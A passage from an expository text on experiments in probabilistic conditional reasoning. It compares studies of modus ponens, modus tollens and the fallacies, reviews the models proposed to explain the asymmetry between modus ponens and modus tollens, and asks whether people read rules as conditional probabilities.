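Students did worse on denying the antecedent than on modus ponens even when the bounds were equally wide, so width does not explain the gap. In one pair of cable-car tasks, both intervals were 50 points wide, and 29 of 30 students answered within them for modus ponens but only 18 of 30 for denying the antecedent. When both premises were certain, every student gave 100% for modus ponens. The right answer for denying the antecedent was then 0 to 100%, which only 4 of 15 students gave in the first experiment and 14 of 30 in the second. Pfeifer and Kleiter suspect that the negations made the task harder and that many students gave numbers close to those in the question.

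The blood donation task also tested whether people's answers depend on the highest possible value of P(A). The bounds on P(B) do not depend on it, so they are 45% and 70% whether the blood belongs to group 0 with 75% certainty or with at least 75%. The average upper answer was 60% in the first case and 72% in the second. Only 16 of 40 answers stayed within the bounds in the second case, compared with 25 in the first. Pfeifer and Kleiter suggest that people took the vaguer premise as a hint to give a vaguer conclusion.

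### When people use their own beliefs

Most experts work from beliefs they already hold. Singmann, Klauer and Over (2014), in *New normative standards of conditional reasoning and the dual-source model*, therefore asked 30 people for their own probabilities. The rules were believable ones about current affairs, such as "If Greece leaves the Euro then Italy will too". Participants rated the rule, then the fact, and then the conclusion with both premises in view. They gave single numbers, which can land inside wide bounds by luck, so the study compared the share of answers within the bounds with the share that random answers would achieve:

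| Inference | Within the bounds | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 87% | 45% |
| Modus tollens | 63% | 65% |
| Affirming the consequent | 60% | 58% |
| Denying the antecedent | 60% | 46% |

Answers were reliably better than chance only for modus ponens. The result was similar for Adams's limit on the doubt about a valid conclusion. Nobody exceeded it for modus ponens, but 20% of the answers exceeded it for modus tollens.

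Evans, Thompson and Over (2015), in *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning*, had 46 Canadian students rate 48 rules, such as "if more people use sunscreen, cases of skin cancer will fall". Half of the students saw each rule, fact and conclusion together as an argument, and 62% of their ratings were within the bounds. The other half rated the same statements in scattered order, and 51% of their ratings were within the bounds. Laying out the argument therefore helps, but both groups did worse than chance on modus tollens.

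Part of the trouble was that the students underrated negated events. On average they gave events a probability of 0.52 and their negations 0.39, though the two should add up to 1. This matters for modus tollens when the rule is weak, and the rules here averaged only about 0.45. If P(B) is 0.52, then P(not-B) should be 0.48, and the lower bound on P(not-A) is 0.13. With 0.39 for not-B, the bound rises to 0.29. Since the students also underrated not-A, their answers were more likely to fall below the bound.

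### Why do people trust modus tollens less?

The same difference shows up in older experiments, where people assume the premises are true and say whether the conclusion follows. A 2001 meta-analysis by Schroyens, Schaeken and d'Ydewalle found that 97% accept modus ponens and only 74% accept modus tollens. For the fallacies, 64% accept affirming the consequent and 56% accept denying the antecedent.

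Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater explain these rates by supposing that people answer with the probability of the conclusion given the fact, which is P(B|A) for modus ponens and P(not-A|not-B) for modus tollens. Both come from one probability distribution. Their paper *Conditional Probability and the Cognitive Science of Conditional Reasoning* compares this model with two others on 65 experiments with 2,774 participants. On average it accounted for 84.5% of the variation among the four acceptance rates. A model based on the material reading, with allowances for errors and for people who hear "if" as "if and only if", accounted for 56%. A model in which people first picture only the case where A and B are both true, and sometimes fail to add the others, accounted for 88.4%, but its lead over the probability model was not statistically significant. Both of these models have three adjustable numbers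 to fit four rates, so their high figures are not very impressive.

The probability model also underestimates the gap between the two valid patterns. Its best-fitting values average 0.54 for P(A), 0.73 for P(B) and 0.89 for P(B|A). These give 0.89 for modus ponens and 0.78 for modus tollens, a gap of 11 points instead of the observed 23.

Oaksford and Chater later dropped the single distribution. In their 2009 *Précis of Bayesian Rationality* they consider the rule "if I turn the key, the car starts". If somebody tells you the car did not start, you assume they turned the key, and you believe the rule less. If you merely see a parked car, you readily conclude nobody has turned the key. On their account the experimenter's "not-B" works like the first case, so people use a lower P(B|A) for modus tollens and the two fallacies than for modus ponens. As in the example of the mechanic with the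 gauge, new evidence about B changes the strength of the rule.

In *A New Probabilistic Explanation of the Modus Ponens–Modus Tollens Asymmetry*, Eva, Hartmann and Singmann accept that the revised model fits the data fairly well. But the model in effect has one free parameter for modus ponens and three for the other three rates, so it could hardly fail to fit. It also doesn't explain how people arrive at the lower value.

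Their own model uses one procedure for all four inferences. A reasoner starts with probabilities for the four combinations of A and B. On hearing the rule, the reasoner sets P(B|A) to 1. On hearing the fact, the reasoner moves its probability a share λ of the way to 1, where λ is between 0 and 1. Among the distributions that meet both conditions, the reasoner adopts the one closest to the original, as measured by a standard quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The resulting belief in the conclusion simplifies to:

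modus ponens: 1 − (1 − λ) × P(not-A and not-B)

modus tollens: 1 − (1 − λ) × P(A and B)

The probabilities on the right are those from before the argument. Unless λ is 1, modus ponens is therefore stronger when "A and B" was more probable beforehand than "neither", and modus tollens is stronger when it was less probable. For a rule about a rare failure, people should trust modus tollens more. (Eva and colleagues also say that the usual asymmetry occurs if P(A) and P(B|A) are both at least 0.5, but this isn't quite enough. If both are 0.5 and P(B|not-A) is 0.2, "A and B" has probability 0.25 and "neither" has 0.40.)

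Eva and colleagues report no fit to data. The last row below uses one of their sets of starting values, with 0.8 for P(A), 0.7 for P(B|A), 0.3 for P(B|not-A), and a λ of 0.5:

| | Modus ponens | Modus tollens | Affirming the consequent | Denying the antecedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average acceptance | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Oaksford and Chater, single distribution | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
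| Eva and colleagues, example | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.42 |

The example comes close for the two valid patterns, but it makes the gap between the fallacies too large, and changing the starting values would not fix this. One of the paper's theorems implies that whenever modus ponens scores higher than modus tollens, affirming the consequent must score higher than denying the antecedent by at least as much. In the meta-analysis the first gap is 23 points and the second is 8, so no single reasoner of this kind would produce those averages. Eva and colleagues warn that one person's degree of belief need not match the share of people who accept an argument. They also cite a 2016 experiment that measured beliefs before and after an argument and found that this kind of updating described them poorly. The asymmetry is well established, but neither explanation for it has been established.

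### Lucy's job interview

Van Rooij and Mirabile (2022), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Entailment*, argue that modus tollens fails for ordinary conditionals, as does repeated modus ponens, which goes from A through two rules to a final conclusion. Adams's logic counts both as valid but rejects contraposition and transitivity, which draw the corresponding conclusions in "if" form.

They tested this in an online experiment with 159 participants, who each read three short stories. In one, Lucy has a degree in finance and lives with her parents. Her mother believes that if Lucy does well in her interview at a bank, she will get the job. Participants first judged whether the mother could conclude that if Lucy does not get the job, she did not do well. Then they learned that the mother had heard that Lucy would not get the job, and judged whether the mother could conclude that Lucy did not do well.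 A second group read a further rule, that Lucy will move closer to the bank if she gets the job. This group judged whether Lucy will move if she does well and then, after learning that she did, whether she will move.

Between 70% and 87% of participants rejected each type of argument, counting the few who answered "I do not know". Putting an argument in "if" form made no clear difference. Participants could nearly always say why the conclusion might be false, for instance because other candidates might have done even better than Lucy. Van Rooij and Mirabile propose a logic in which a new fact supports a conclusion only if the old rules support "if the fact, then the conclusion". Modus tollens fails in this logic because contraposition fails.

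The best reply, from a reviewer of van Rooij and Mirabile's paper, is that people may reject the argument about Lucy because they no longer believe one of its premises. Once the mother hears that Lucy did not get the job, she may doubt that doing well would have been enough, and an argument with a doubtful premise can be valid without being convincing. Van Rooij and Mirabile answer that one could say the same about contraposition, which Adams agrees is invalid, and that separating the explanations would take many more experiments.

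The reply is stronger than this answer suggests, because a valid argument with uncertain premises need not make its conclusion probable. If the mother gives each of the two rules a strength of 0.7 and is certain that Lucy did well, the probability that Lucy will move can be as low as 0.49, and Adams's limit allows an even lower value. Refusing to draw the conclusion is then reasonable, and the experiment did not measure how probable people thought the premises were. Its results show that people do not treat these patterns as safe when the rules have exceptions, but not that people break the bounds. They also do not show how often people reject a single modus ponens, because the analysis left out anyone who rejected either of two such arguments included as a check.

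### Which reading do the data favour?

The car park and cable-car tasks can't show whether people read the rule as a conditional probability or as a material conditional, because "80% of the red cars have two doors" already states a conditional frequency. The rule in the blood donation task can be read either way. With 60% for the rule and 75% for the fact, the lower bound is 45% on the conditional reading and 35% on the material one. The average lower answer was 47%, but people who just multiplied the two numbers would also get 45%.

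Singmann and colleagues tested the readings directly by asking participants to rate the rule and, later, each quantity that it might express. Across all answers, ratings of the rule correlated 0.84 with P(B|A), 0.61 with P(A and B) and only 0.09 with P(not A, or B). When the analysis included all the quantities together, only P(B|A) still predicted the rating of the rule. P(B|not-A) had no effect, so people did not rate a rule lower when B was common without A, although the formal definition of MYCIN's certainty factor would require them to.

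For believable rules with a causal link, as most expert rules are, there is strong evidence that people use the conditional reading rather than the material one. Evans and colleagues note that most people follow this reading but some do not, and that it is more common among people of higher cognitive ability. Singmann and colleagues tested only 30 people and 16 rules. None of these experiments tested whether people mean the reliability of their evidence when they state a rule's strength, as the belief-function encoding assumes. A system that asks experts for a rule's strength should therefore ask explicitly, for example, how often the pressure drops when a seal has failed.
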